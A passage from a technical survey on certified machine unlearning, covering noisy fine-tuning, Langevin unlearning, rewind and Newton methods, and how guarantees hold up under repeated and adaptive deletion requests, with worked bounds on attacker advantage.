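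Even ridge regression can't be unlearned from the trained weights and the deleted record alone, although a Newton step unlearns it exactly when the Hessian is available. Suppose each weight belongs to one category of records, and a category has equally many labels of +1 and −1. Its weight is zero whether it has two records or six. If the owner deletes one record with label +1, retraining gives −1/(1 + λ) in the first case and −1/(5 + λ) in the second, where λ is the penalty. The trained weight is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which value is correct.

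The model can support such deletions only if it stores more than ordinary training would. Radić and colleagues prove this for threshold classifiers. If the unlearned model almost always has to match the retrained one, handling m deletions requires storing about m · log(N/n) bits of information about the training data, where N is the number of possible inputs and n is the number of training records. An ordinary threshold contains log(N/n) bits. With 1,000 records and a million possible inputs, that is 10 bits for the ordinary classifier and about 200 for one that can unlearn 20 records. If the owner publishes this larger model before any deletion, it exposes more about everyone in the training data.

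DP training is also a forget-only method, since the owner leaves the model unchanged. It avoids the contradiction because its noise spreads out the retrained models until those from neighbouring datasets overlap. No single threshold is then correct, but the noise also makes the model less accurate.

### Records still in the training data

All these savings come from protecting fewer people. DP with ε = 0.1 caps the attacker's advantage at 0.05 for every record, from the first publication onwards. A certificate with ε = 0.1 gives the same cap only for deleted records and only after unlearning. Before the first deletion request, Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm lets the owner publish the exact minimiser, from which an attacker who knows all the other records may be able to tell with certainty whether a given person's record is included.

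The noise added at a deletion does little to protect the records that remain. In the earlier example with n = 60,000 and λ = 0.1, a Newton step for one deletion leaves an error of at most 0.00000014. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard Gaussian formula then requires a noise level of 0.0000007 per weight, which limits an attacker's advantage on the deleted record to 0.08. But a retained record can move the model by up to 0.00017, about 250 times the noise, and an attacker testing for a record with that much influence is practically certain to be right. Even for a record with a hundredth of that influence, the best attacker would have an advantage of about 0.78.

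An owner can combine the two guarantees by training with moderate DP noise and adding more when someone asks for deletion. Benarroch and colleagues consider a ridge regression as large as the one in their experiment, but with inputs and targets scaled to length at most 1. They calculate that the training noise alone gives (1.64, 10⁻⁵)-DP. Their Gaussian bound then limits the advantage against any single record to about 0.17. But their unlearning steps use the retained records again, so this limit doesn't necessarily hold for the model the owner publishes after a deletion.

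## Neural networks: noisy fine-tuning

Every certificate for convex models needs a bound on the distance between the unlearned and the retrained model, because the amount of noise depends on that distance. No such useful bound exists for neural networks. Koloskova and colleagues instead clip the model so that the distance cannot exceed a known limit, then add noise to hide the remaining difference while training continues on the retain set. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, describes noisy fine-tuning as the typical way to certify models with non-convex losses.

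### Why the convex proofs fail

Under a strongly convex loss, a record with a small gradient can move the minimum only a little. This is no longer true if the loss has several minima. Take a model with a single weight w and the loss (w² − 1)² − aw, where a is the sum of the records' contributions. The loss has one minimum near w = 1 and another near w = −1. Gradient descent from w = 0 ends near the first if a is positive and near the second if a is negative. If a is 0.001 with a certain record and −0.001 without it, training ends near 1 but retraining without the record ends near −1.

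A Newton step from the trained model moves the weight by only 0.00025, to the local minimum of its current basin. An attacker who knows the retain set expects a weight near −1, so they recognise the deletion immediately unless the noise is large enough to hide a difference of 2.

Real networks have vast numbers of minima, and the random initial weights and the order of the data also influence which one training reaches. The distributions of the unlearned and retrained models may still be close, but nobody knows how to prove it for an ordinary network. The proofs for the convex case also use limits on how fast the gradient or the curvature can change. These limits are hard to compute for a network and don't exist for activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU.

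### The algorithm

Noisy fine-tuning makes no assumption about the loss or about how the owner trained the original model. It has three stages:

1. The owner clips the trained model. If the vector of all weights is longer than a chosen radius, the owner scales it down to that radius.
2. For a fixed number of steps, the owner trains on the retain set, clips again and adds Gaussian noise to every weight.
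3. The owner fine-tunes on the retain set without clipping or noise until the accuracy recovers.

The two versions of the method differ in the second stage. *Model clipping* scales the whole weight vector back to a radius C₂ after each gradient step, before adding the noise. *Gradient clipping* limits the length of each gradient to C₁ and does not clip the weights again after the initial clipping to a radius C₀.

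The proof compares a run starting from the original model with one starting from a retrained model. Koloskova and colleagues use the second run as the reference, so the bound applies to an owner who never had the deleted records only if that owner also runs all three stages.

### Why each noisy step hides more

In the model-clipping version, two clipped models are at most 2C₂ apart. If the noise has standard deviation σ = 2C₂, then after one noisy step the weights of the two runs follow Gaussian distributions whose centres are at most one standard deviation apart. These distributions overlap by at least 61.7%, so one can pair the random draws to make both runs reach exactly the same weights with at least that probability. Once the weights match, they stay the same, because both runs continue with the same retain set and one can give them the same noise. If the weights still differ, the next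 step again makes them match with a probability of at least 61.7%. The probability that they differ after T steps is therefore at most 0.383^T, which also bounds the attacker's advantage.

Koloskova and colleagues state the result for a target ε and δ. Write θ(r) for the δ that goes with ε when two Gaussians are r standard deviations apart:

θ(r) = Φ(r/2 − ε/r) − e^ε · Φ(−r/2 − ε/r).

Each noisy step multiplies δ by at most θ(2C₂/σ) and leaves ε unchanged. If the owner adds no noise before the first step, the initial δ is at most 1, and the certificate holds once

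T ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/θ(2C₂/σ)).

For ε = 1 and σ = 2C₂, θ is 0.127. The owner needs six steps to reach δ = 10⁻⁵, since 11.51/2.06 ≈ 5.6. The last column of the table uses the same lemma with ε = 0, because δ is then the total variation distance.

| Noisy steps | δ at ε = 1 | Cap on the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.383 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.147 |
| 3 | 0.0020 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.00026 | 0.022 |
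| 5 | 0.000033 | 0.0082 |
| 6 | 0.0000042 | 0.0032 |

The certificate with ε = 1 guarantees only that the advantage against the final model is at most 0.462. The proof gives an upper bound almost 150 times lower.

A single step would need a noise level of about 7.5 · C₂ to reach δ = 10⁻⁵ at ε = 1, almost four times 2C₂. Even 2C₂ is a lot, because noise at that level is added to every weight, while C₂ limits the length of the whole weight vector. In a network with 20,000 weights, the noise vector would be about 283 times the maximum length of the clipped weight vector.

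The final stage causes no further privacy loss. It uses only the noisy model and the retain set, and it is the same procedure in both runs, so it cannot make the runs easier to tell apart. This assumes that the owner doesn't use the forget set to choose the learning rate or the stopping time.

### Clipping gradients instead

With gradient clipping, the runs start at most 2C₀ apart. Each step with learning rate γ can push them apart by another 2γC₁, since two clipped gradients may point in opposite directions. Over T steps, the noise has to mask a total gap of up to 2C₀ + 2γC₁T.

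The proof spreads this gap over the steps. It measures leakage by the Rényi divergence of order q, a distance that weights large probability ratios more heavily as q increases. Hiding a share s of the gap with noise σ costs q · s²/(2σ²). Because the cost grows with the square of the share, T equal shares together cost only 1/T as much as hiding the same gap in one step. Converting the total into ε and δ gives

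σ² = 9 · ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + γC₁T)² / (ε²T).

The noise per step is smallest at T = C₀/(γC₁) steps. With C₀ = 0.1, C₁ = 10 and γ = 0.001, T is 10, and the formula gives σ = 0.64 for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Adding noise to the clipped model only once, which Koloskova and colleagues call output perturbation, would require σ = 0.97 by the standard formula.

The ten smaller doses add up to about 2.0 of noise per weight, more than the single large dose. Splitting the noise helps only if the gradient steps in between can repair some of the damage. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also makes earlier noise fade, but it shrinks what remains of the original model at the same rate.

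### Accuracy and computation

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with a network of about 4,000 weights and on CIFAR-10 with one of about 20,000. The forget set was a random 10% of the data, and the stated guarantee was (1, 10⁻⁵). For CIFAR-10, they counted the passes through the data (epochs) that each method needed to reach a given accuracy:

| Target accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
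|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The saving in computation falls from half at 30% accuracy to about a fifth at 50%. The noisy stage takes fewer than 100 steps, so almost all of the computation used is ordinary fine-tuning.

Other experiments used a frozen ResNet-18, pretrained on the public image collection ImageNet, and trained a small three-layer network with roughly 20,000 weights on top. The certificate covers the whole model because the frozen part never saw the private data. On CIFAR-10, noisy fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy in 9 epochs, 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 60% in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining.

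DP training did much worse, staying below 20% on CIFAR-100 for all 50 epochs, although it had an easier task. Its forget set was 0.5% of the data (250 of 50,000 images) instead of 10%, and its target was ε = 50 for that whole set. Even this weak group guarantee requires an ε of about 0.2 per image.

### The noise in the experiments

The published settings for gradient clipping don't match the stated ε. One CIFAR-10 run used the values from the example above (C₀ = 0.1, C₁ = 10, γ = 0.001, ten steps and very light weight decay), but its noise level was 0.089, about a seventh of the 0.64 that the formula requires.

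For a run labelled ε = 1, the published values and the more precise version of the theorem give a Rényi divergence of at most q for every order q. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the conversion that Koloskova and colleagues cite turns this into an ε of about 7.1. Other runs labelled ε = 1 give the same result. The noise also changes by a factor of √10 between successive labels of 0.1, 1 and 10, whereas the formula requires a factor of 10. The experiments seem to have used ε as a limit on the divergence divided by q. If so, the three labels correspond to ε values of about 1.9, 7.1 and 30.

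For membership inference, the difference is smaller than it appears from these numbers. As q approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and Pinsker's inequality limits the advantage to the square root of half that value. This caps the advantage at 0.71 for the runs labelled ε = 1, compared with 0.46 for a true ε of 1. The cap is 0.22 for the runs labelled 0.1, but Koloskova and colleagues found that these runs were significantly less accurate.

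### A certificate for every starting point

Dolgova and Stich (2026) point out in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* that the certificate for noisy fine-tuning has a more basic limit. Its proof never uses the fact that the original and retrained models are both trained networks. Clipping brings any two models close together, so the certificate also holds between the original model and one with random weights.

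Suppose noisy fine-tuning from the original model fails to reach 80% accuracy in 5% of runs. With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, the same procedure started from random weights, which is a form of retraining, fails in at most about 5% · e, or 13.6%, of runs. So if the certificate is strong, unlearning can't be both accurate and much faster than retraining, because retraining could use the same procedure and take the same time.

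The source of the savings on CIFAR-10 is unclear. Koloskova and colleagues show one run in which accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps, then overtook retraining within about an epoch. They conclude that the noise had not fully erased the earlier training. In that run, however, weight decay halved every weight at each step, so the original model, clipped to length 20, had shrunk to a length of 0.00000002 by the end. The clipped gradients could add at most 0.2, while the noise vector had a length of about 40.

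Useful knowledge from the original training seems unlikely to survive that noise. The noise may instead have provided a better random starting point than the standard initialisation, which a run from random weights would test. Koloskova and colleagues also list different clipping and noise settings for different compute budgets, so tuning may explain part of the gain.

The noise does more lasting damage to larger networks. Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They also prove that, for a fixed learning rate and fixed clipping limits, their analysis requires a minimum amount of noise per step, however many steps the owner takes. A better analysis might allow less noise.

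### Estimating the distance to the retrained model

Dolgova and Stich divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, so each step disturbs fewer weights and training is more stable. The noise per weight stays the same.

The second change replaces the worst-case distance 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. The estimate comes from ten pairs of networks trained with the same initial weights, random seeds and data order. One network in each pair trains on all the data, and the other on all of it except a forget set of the relevant kind. A high quantile of the ten distances, or a similarly cautious value, then determines the noise.

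With both changes, deleting one class from CIFAR-10 took 0.85 minutes, compared with 46 minutes for retraining. Test accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for the retrained model. A speedup this large is consistent with the argument about random weights because the certificate no longer covers every starting point.

The guarantee now holds only if the true distance is below the estimate. If all ten measured distances are below the chosen value, one can say with 95% confidence only that a new pair will exceed it less than 26% of the time. This failure probability adds to the cap on the attacker's advantage, so ten pairs are far too few to support a δ of 10⁻⁵. The estimate also applies only to deletions like those measured, such as a random tenth of the data, and not to the worst forget set. Measuring ten pairs takes twenty training runs, which is worthwhile only if the owner can use the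 estimate for many requests.

### Langevin unlearning

In Chien, Wang and colleagues' *Langevin Unlearning* (2024), the owner trains by gradient descent with Gaussian noise at every step, and after an unlearning request continues the same noisy process on the retain set. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) describes the method's noise level as fixed at training time, with only the number of further steps depending on the request.

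Noisy training makes the finished model a random draw from a distribution. If the owner deletes a few records, the distributions of models trained with and without them are already fairly close, as in DP training. Continuing the noisy training on the retain set then moves the first distribution closer to the second. Chien and colleagues track how the Rényi divergence between the two falls and use this to choose the number of steps.

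On a strongly convex loss with highest curvature L and lowest curvature m, a gradient step with step size 1/L multiplies the distance between two models by at most 1 − m/L. If L/m = 100, the distance shrinks by at least 1% per step, so about 460 steps are enough to reduce it to a hundredth of its initial value.

For non-convex losses, the proof needs a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition which ensures that the noisy process moves quickly through the whole distribution. If the loss has two deep valleys, this movement can be very slow. The typical time to cross between them grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the strength of the noise, so a ratio of 20 multiplies the time by about 500 million. The theorem still holds, but it may require too many steps to be practical.

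Koloskova and colleagues add that the owner must know the smoothness constant (L above) to set the noise, which they think limits the method mainly to smooth convex tasks such as logistic regression. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends the approach to training on small batches of data.

The reference is a model retrained on the retain set with the same noisy training. The bound therefore applies directly to an owner who never had the deleted records and publishes a model without an additional unlearning phase. The drawback is that every model is trained with noise from the start.

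### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

In Mu and Klabjan's *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024), the model owner loads a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, from K steps before the end of the original training. The owner then trains it for K steps on the retain set and adds Gaussian noise to the result. The reference is retraining from scratch with the same initial weights and the same final noise.

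To set the noise, the owner needs a bound on the distance between the two models before the noise. Deleting m of n records changes the average gradient by at most 2Gm/n, where G limits the gradient of any one record. With step size η and smoothness constant L, each step can also stretch an existing gap by a factor of 1 + ηL. Following both runs to the end gives a distance of at most

(2Gm/(nL)) · ((1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K).

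Suppose G = L = 1 and η = 0.1, and the owner deletes a tenth of the data after 40 training steps. Rewinding 5 steps leaves a bound of 8.7. Rewinding 35 steps leaves a bound of 3.4, because the later steps can amplify a small early gap. Only rewinding all 40, which is retraining, brings the bound to zero. For a training run of 400 steps, rewinding 50 leaves a bound of about 7 · 10¹⁵.

Mu and Klabjan stress that the owner can use the algorithm on models trained without any plan to unlearn later. But the theorem covers only full-batch training, where every step uses the entire dataset, and the exponential growth allows only short runs. Sarmasarkar and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-100 under these conditions, with 40 steps and a rewind of 5. The network reached about 4% accuracy even before unlearning, while the same kind of network reached about 55% with 400 epochs of ordinary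 small-batch training.

### Newton steps for deep networks

A Newton step needs positive curvature in every direction, which a deep network's loss may not have. Zhang, Dong and colleagues' *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. The step is well defined if λ is greater than −λ_min, where λ_min is the lowest curvature of the loss on the retain set. The method also assumes that the curvature changes at a rate of at most M.

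The damping makes the step possible but weakens the guarantee. If the original model is at most a distance D from the minimum that serves as the reference, the distance after the step is at most

D · (λ + MD/2) / (λ + λ_min).

This follows from comparing the damped curvature at the original model with the true curvature along the path between the two models. When the curvature is strongly positive and D is small, the fraction is well below 1. If λ_min is negative, the fraction is greater than 1, so the bound is worse after the step than before it. With λ = 1, λ_min = −0.5, M = 1 and D = 1, the bound rises from 1 to 3. The step may bring the model closer in practice, but this analysis can't prove it, and an owner who relied on the analysis would need less noise without the update.

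Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe the certificate as valid only for convex losses, although Zhang and colleagues designed the method for non-convex ones. Even if it does apply to non-convex losses, the owner needs a valid D and λ_min, and Koloskova and colleagues object that the proof relies on a unique optimal model. The certificate compares the unlearned model with an exact minimum on the retain set plus noise. Ordinary training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and a retrained network may end up near a different one. The certificate therefore doesn't limit how well an attacker can tell the unlearned model from a network retrained in the ordinary way.

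| Method | Conditions on the loss | Conditions on the original training | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | None | None | Retrained model after the same clipping, noise and fine-tuning |
| Langevin unlearning | Smooth, with a known constant; log-Sobolev inequality | Noise at every step | Model retrained with the same noisy steps |
| Rewind-to-delete | Smooth, with known constants | Full-batch, with a saved checkpoint | Retrained model with the same final noise |
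| Damped Newton step | Slowly changing curvature; known lowest curvature | Ends at a minimum | Minimum on the retain set, with noise |

### The largest certified models

Among these methods, the largest networks with a worst-case certificate and useful accuracy have about 20,000 trainable weights. They include the small networks on top of a much larger frozen ResNet-18. Their stated ε is 1, but the published noise for gradient clipping is only enough for an ε of about 7. Dolgova and Stich's conditional certificates cover a 4.36-million-weight network on MNIST, and ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10, with all weights trained on the private data.

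As of late 2026, no method for removing chosen records from a large language model appears to offer a certificate with useful accuracy. The theorem for noisy fine-tuning holds for models of any size, so an owner could apply it to a large language model. But with a billion weights and the noise level from the six-step example, the noise vector would be about 63,000 times as long as the clipped weight vector, so the final stage would amount to training a new model.

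The closest alternative is DP training. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained entirely with DP, on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models. The model's DP guarantee serves as an unlearning certificate, though a weaker one when someone's text appears in many records. *VaultGemma* warns against the common shortcut of applying DP only when fine-tuning an existing model. This shortcut provides a certificate for the fine-tuning data but not for the much larger pretraining data.

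## Repeated and adaptive deletion requests

Most of the bounds so far cover a single deletion request. In practice, a model's owner may receive requests for years, and each update starts from a model that still contains errors from earlier updates. People may also request deletion because of something the published model revealed about them. A bound that holds for one request can fail in either situation.

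### How errors add up

In Guo and colleagues' method for convex models, the gradient residual after T deletions is at most T · R, where R is the bound for a single deletion. Their Newton step removes only the deleted record's contribution to the gradient, so the residual from earlier deletions remains. The proof treats the current model as the exact minimiser of a loss with an extra linear term that cancels the old residual. A linear term has no curvature, so the argument for one deletion applies again, and each new deletion adds at most R.

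In the earlier example with 60,001 records, λ = 0.01 and noise chosen for ε = 0.1, the Gaussian trade-off curve then gives these caps:

| Deletions | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the advantage | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.43 | 0.75 |

Deleting ten records in a single step multiplies the bound by 100, while deleting them in ten separate steps multiplies it by only 10, because the owner recomputes the curvature before each step.

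The growth stops if the Newton step uses the full gradient on the retain set, because the step also corrects the old error. Suppose each deletion moves the minimum by 0.1 and a Newton step squares the remaining distance, as it roughly does near the minimum. The error after the first deletion is 0.01. The next step starts at most 0.11 away and leaves an error of at most 0.0121. The error never exceeds 0.013, however many deletions follow. If errors of 0.01 added up instead, they would reach 1 after 100 deletions.

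An analysis from November 2026, *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, proves a result of this kind for models whose number of weights is proportional to the number of records. The owner can delete a fixed share of the data, one record at a time. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, a smooth convex loss, a strongly convex penalty and a deletion order fixed in advance. The number of Newton steps per deletion depends on what the owner keeps between requests and on what the certificate covers:

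| Model kept between requests | Certificate for each release separately | Certificate for the whole sequence of releases |
|---|---|---|
| An unpublished model without noise | 1 | 2 |
| Only the published, noisy model | 2 | 3 |

For this update rule and these noise levels, fewer steps are not always enough. An owner who keeps only the published model needs an extra step because the next update has to remove the old noise as well as the deleted record's influence.

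This effect was large in simulations with 1,200 records and 300 weights. At the 300th deletion, with noise chosen to protect the whole sequence, the starting model was on average 3,347 times as far from the retrained model as the method tolerates. One Newton step reduced the distance to 139 times the tolerance, and the final model was at 0.028 times the tolerance before fresh noise was added. In a separate test with 3,000 deletions, three Newton steps were enough for all but 14, which the algorithm completed with gradient descent. Using gradient descent throughout would have taken about 125 times as many operations.

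### One release or all of them

Certifying each release separately does not protect against an attacker who saves every release. The small differences from the retrained models may all support the same conclusion, while the noise is drawn fresh each time and partly averages out. With Gaussian noise, T releases that each have parameter μ have a combined parameter of √T · μ.

The number of releases still matters when the error no longer grows. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, as in the simulations, the noise used to certify each release separately caps the attacker's advantage at about 0.04 for any one release. If every error were as large as the method allows, an attacker who combined all 300 releases could reach an advantage of 0.58. To keep the cap at 0.04 for the whole sequence, the owner needs about 17 (√300) times as much noise for the same error tolerance.

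### Splitting one user's records across several requests

With retraining as the reference, a certificate after 100 requests has to hide all 100 deleted groups at once. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (October 2026) instead uses a separate reference for each request: a run in which the current group's records were never in the data, but all other requests happened exactly as they did. The certificate then has to hide only the current group, and the noise stays bounded no matter how many requests came before.

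This change greatly reduces the computation needed for long sequences of requests. In a test on handwritten digits from 2,480 people, 100 of them requested deletion, and each deletion was certified at ε = 0.5. With 51 gradient steps per request, average accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 88.4% for the original model and 76.6% for DP training that covered the largest user. For single-record requests, Langevin unlearning, which uses retraining as its reference, needed about 474 more steps with each new request. From the third request onwards, it took more steps than retraining.

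The new reference is valid only if the other requests would have arrived anyway. If one person's departure causes a colleague to leave, the colleague's request would not have arrived without the first person. An attacker could then detect the first departure by counting requests, no matter how much noise the owner added to the model.

An experiment in the same paper tests what happens if the owner ignores this condition. The target was an artificial user with 16 copies of one image, all with the same wrong label, in a dataset of 22,460 images. The owner deleted these records in one, two, four or eight consecutive requests, and certified each request at ε = 1 as if it came from a different person. The attacker knew all the other records and saw the final model's weights. To obtain a score, the attacker ran the whole process without noise, once with the target and once without, and then measured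 how far the final model's weights lay in the direction of the difference between the two results.

The researchers ran the process 1,024 times with the target and 1,024 times without it. They estimated μ from the gap between the two groups' average scores. The last column gives the value of the Gaussian formula 2Φ(μ/2) − 1 for that estimate.

| Requests for the same 16 records | Measured μ (95% interval) | Advantage (95% interval) |
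|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.147 (0.061 to 0.238) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09) |
| 2 | 0.365 (0.279 to 0.458) | 0.14 (0.11 to 0.18) |
| 4 | 0.565 (0.475 to 0.654) | 0.22 (0.19 to 0.26) |
| 8 | 0.906 (0.814 to 0.998) | 0.35 (0.32 to 0.38) |
| Certified level | 0.296 | 0.12 |

With eight requests, the measured μ was 3.1 times the certified level. The evidence for two requests is weaker because the interval just includes the certified level. An advantage of 0.35 is below 0.462, the general cap for ε = 1, but above the Gaussian certificate's limit of 0.12. At the same δ, a μ of 0.906 corresponds to an ε of about 3.6.

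The increase occurs because a request for two records gets about an eighth of the noise of a request for 16. The five gradient steps after each request remove only about 9% of the deleted records' influence, so most of it remains when the next request arrives. By the eighth request, the combined influence relative to the noise should be about 5.8 times that of a single request for all 16 records. The measured ratio was 6.2.

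The experiment used a deliberately extreme user. For a real writer with 101 images, the measured advantage never exceeded about 0.06, even with eight requests. To restore the guarantee for every user, the owner can certify dependent requests jointly, but this requires more noise. If all requests in a long sequence depend on one another, the noise is about 11 times as high with 5 steps per request and 1.6 times as high with 51 steps.

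### Requests that react to the published model

Deletion requests can also be adaptive, meaning that they depend on what the model's owner has published. For example, security researchers might show that a model exposes certain people, who then ask for their data to be deleted. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that a method that is exact for requests fixed in advance can fail when requests are adaptive.

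In SISA, a method by Bourtoule and colleagues, the owner splits the data at random into shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. To delete a record, the owner retrains only the model for its shard. If deletion requests don't depend on the random split, the result has the same distribution as full retraining, so ε is 0 and no attacker can tell the two apart better than by guessing.

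Gupta and colleagues' counterexample uses a dataset with two copies of every record, split into three shards. Each model is a lookup table that stores only the labels in its own shard. If a record's two copies are in different shards, two of the three models have its label and the majority vote is correct. If they are in the same shard, only one model has the label and the vote fails. The published predictions are correct for about two thirds of the records and reveal which pairs share a shard.

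Now everyone whose record the ensemble classifies correctly asks for deletion. Only pairs within a single shard remain, so the unlearned ensemble gets every remaining record wrong. Full retraining would draw a new split and again get about two thirds of the records right. If 10 pairs remain, a retrained ensemble gets them all wrong with probability 3⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. An attacker who checks whether every record is misclassified can tell unlearning from retraining with an advantage of more than 0.9999.

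The same idea works on neural networks if the owner publishes the model for every shard. A network is often most confident about records it trained on, so the attacker assigns each record to the shard whose model is most confident in the correct label. With six shards on CIFAR-10, this guess was right for only 30% of records, compared with 17% by chance. The attacker then requested deletion of every record assigned to the first three shards and checked whether those shards' models became less accurate than the others.

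Retrained models show this pattern half the time by symmetry, so the test's advantage can't exceed 0.5. After unlearning, the pattern appeared in 89% to 95% of cases (a 95% interval from 300 trials), which gives an advantage of 0.39 to 0.45. With two shards, the advantage was 0.45 to 0.49.

Gupta and colleagues point out that adaptive requests don't cause this problem if the method is deterministic or draws its randomness only after the request arrives. Their examples include Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm, which adds noise after the Newton step, and Guo and colleagues' method. But the latter draws its random term b before training. Someone who knows the training data can compute b from the published model and ask for deletion only if, say, b's first coordinate is positive. That coordinate is then always positive in the unlearned model but only half the time in a retrained one, so the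 advantage is about 0.5.

### Restoring the guarantee by hiding the random choices

Gupta and colleagues prove that a guarantee for deletion requests fixed in advance extends to adaptive requests if everything the owner publishes is differentially private with respect to the algorithm's random choices. This condition hides those choices, such as which shard each record went to, but does not protect the records themselves.

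The proof treats the requests as computed from the published outputs, so if those outputs reveal little about the random choices, the requests do too. Even given all the requests, the random choices then have almost the same distribution as freshly drawn ones. If the choices were freshly drawn, the requests would not depend on them and the original guarantee would apply.

For m independent random choices, such as one per shard, and publications that satisfy DP with parameters ε and δ, the certificate's own ε increases by an amount of the order of

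ε²m + m√(δ/ε).

The failure probability also increases, by about the square root of e^(−ε²m) + m√(δ/ε). Reducing the first term's contribution to 1% requires ε²m to be at least 9.2, but increasing ε²m also raises the certificate's ε. If the unknown constant in the formula were 1, ε would rise by 9.2, which would allow an advantage of 0.9998. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their constants will not give useful parameters in most realistic settings.

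In the experiments, much less noise was enough to stop the paper's own attack. On CIFAR-10 with six shards, noisy training reduced the rate of the telltale pattern to between 49% and 60%, which is consistent with guessing but also with an advantage of 0.10. Accuracy before deletion fell from 57% to 48%. A more sophisticated attack might still succeed at this noise level.

### The four-number example

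Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, argue that adaptive requests can expose a deleted record even if the owner retrains from scratch. In their example, every record is one of the numbers −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the model is the sum of the records. The owner deletes records by adding up the remaining ones, which gives exactly the same result as retraining, so ε and δ are both 0.

An attacker wants to know whether a certain person's record was −1 or 1. The other two records are −2 and 2. The attacker never sees the original sum of the three records or the deletion requests, but knows how people react to that sum. If it is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does.

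| | The record is −1 | The record is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | −2, −1, 2 | −2, 1, 2 |
| Original sum | −1 | 1 |
| Deleted records | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |
| Retain set | 2 | −2 |
| Published sum after deletion | 2 | −2 |

The person's record is deleted in both cases, but a published sum of 2 shows that it was −1, and a sum of −2 shows that it was 1. An attacker who uses this rule is always right, so the advantage is 1.

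This doesn't contradict the theorems for certified unlearning. Those theorems compare an unlearned model with one retrained on the same retain set, and here the two models are identical. But the retain set depends on the deleted record. The record affected the original sum, the sum affected the requests, and the requests determined which records remained. Retraining on that set doesn't remove this information. Gupta and colleagues' reduction doesn't help either, because the algorithm uses no randomness that the owner could hide.

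A similar leak is possible when requests arrive one at a time. Suppose a system publishes the median of an odd number of distinct values, and the person whose value is the median will replace it at step i. At each step before i, an accomplice replaces a randomly chosen record with a copy of the first published median. Once the accomplice has replaced at least one record above the median and one below it, the median stays the same even after the person replaces their value, so the system still publishes the exact value they deleted. Chourasia and Shah prove that the deleted value leaks in this way with probability at least 1 − (1/2)^(i−3), which is 99.2% at step 10.

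### A definition that does not rely on retraining

Chourasia and Shah conclude that indistinguishability from retraining, the usual definition of deletion, is unsound. They also consider it too narrow. A system that always publishes the same untrained model reveals nothing about anyone, but it fails the definition because a retrained model would be different.

Their alternative requires that the owner keep no secret state that deleted records could have influenced, and that the published model be close to the output of some reference algorithm that receives the original dataset with the target record already replaced. This algorithm can depend on how people choose their requests, but it never receives the deleted record or any actual request that the record influenced.

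They measure closeness by Rényi divergence, with a limit ε_dd at some order q. Because the reference stays the same whatever the deleted record was, they can prove that

advantage ≤ √(2 · ε_dd).

The cap is 0.14 for ε_dd = 0.01 and 0.45 for ε_dd = 0.1. When ε_dd is 0.5 or more, the formula gives no useful cap. As q grows, a second bound approaches e^(ε_dd) − 1, which is lower than the first cap when ε_dd is small. At ε_dd = 0.1, this value is 0.105.

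In the four-number example, the reference would have to be close to a model that always outputs 2 and to one that always outputs −2. The best choice is to output each with probability ½. This requires ε_dd = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which makes e^(ε_dd) − 1 equal to 1. The new definition therefore gives no protection at the only level this example can satisfy, as it should.

### Why the remaining records need protection too

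Chourasia and Shah prove that no method can meet their definition at a strong level if it exposes the remaining records. Suppose an attacker can test the original model for a certain record and the updated model for a remaining record, each with advantage a. An accomplice runs the first test and makes requests that turn the rest of the dataset into one of two versions, depending on the result. After the target record is deleted, the attacker uses the second test to find out which version remains.

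The two advantages multiply, so this attacker's advantage on the deleted record is at least a². In the four-number example, both tests are perfect, so a² is 1. The bound falls to 0.25 when a is 0.5 and to 0.0025 when a is 0.05. The theorem shows that some protection for remaining records is necessary, although this attack weakens quickly as that protection improves.

DP for the remaining records is also sufficient. If a method satisfies the new definition at level ε_dd for requests fixed in advance, and each model satisfies Rényi DP at level ε_dp for records that remain, the definition holds for adaptive requests at level

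ε_dd + p · ε_dp,

where p is the number of earlier models that influence the requests. With both parameters at 0.005, the advantage is at most 0.20 if p = 3. If p = 100, the total is 0.505 and the formula no longer gives a useful limit.

Chourasia and Shah meet both conditions by training with noisy gradient descent and continuing it on the updated data after each request, as in Langevin unlearning. The noise protects the remaining records, and the additional steps erase the deleted ones. For strongly convex objectives, deletion takes 4κ · ln(ε_dp/ε_dd) steps, where κ measures how unevenly curved the loss is. With κ = 10 and a deletion guarantee ten times as strict as the DP guarantee, this is about 92 steps. Making the model accurate again may take more steps.

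### When retraining is still a valid reference

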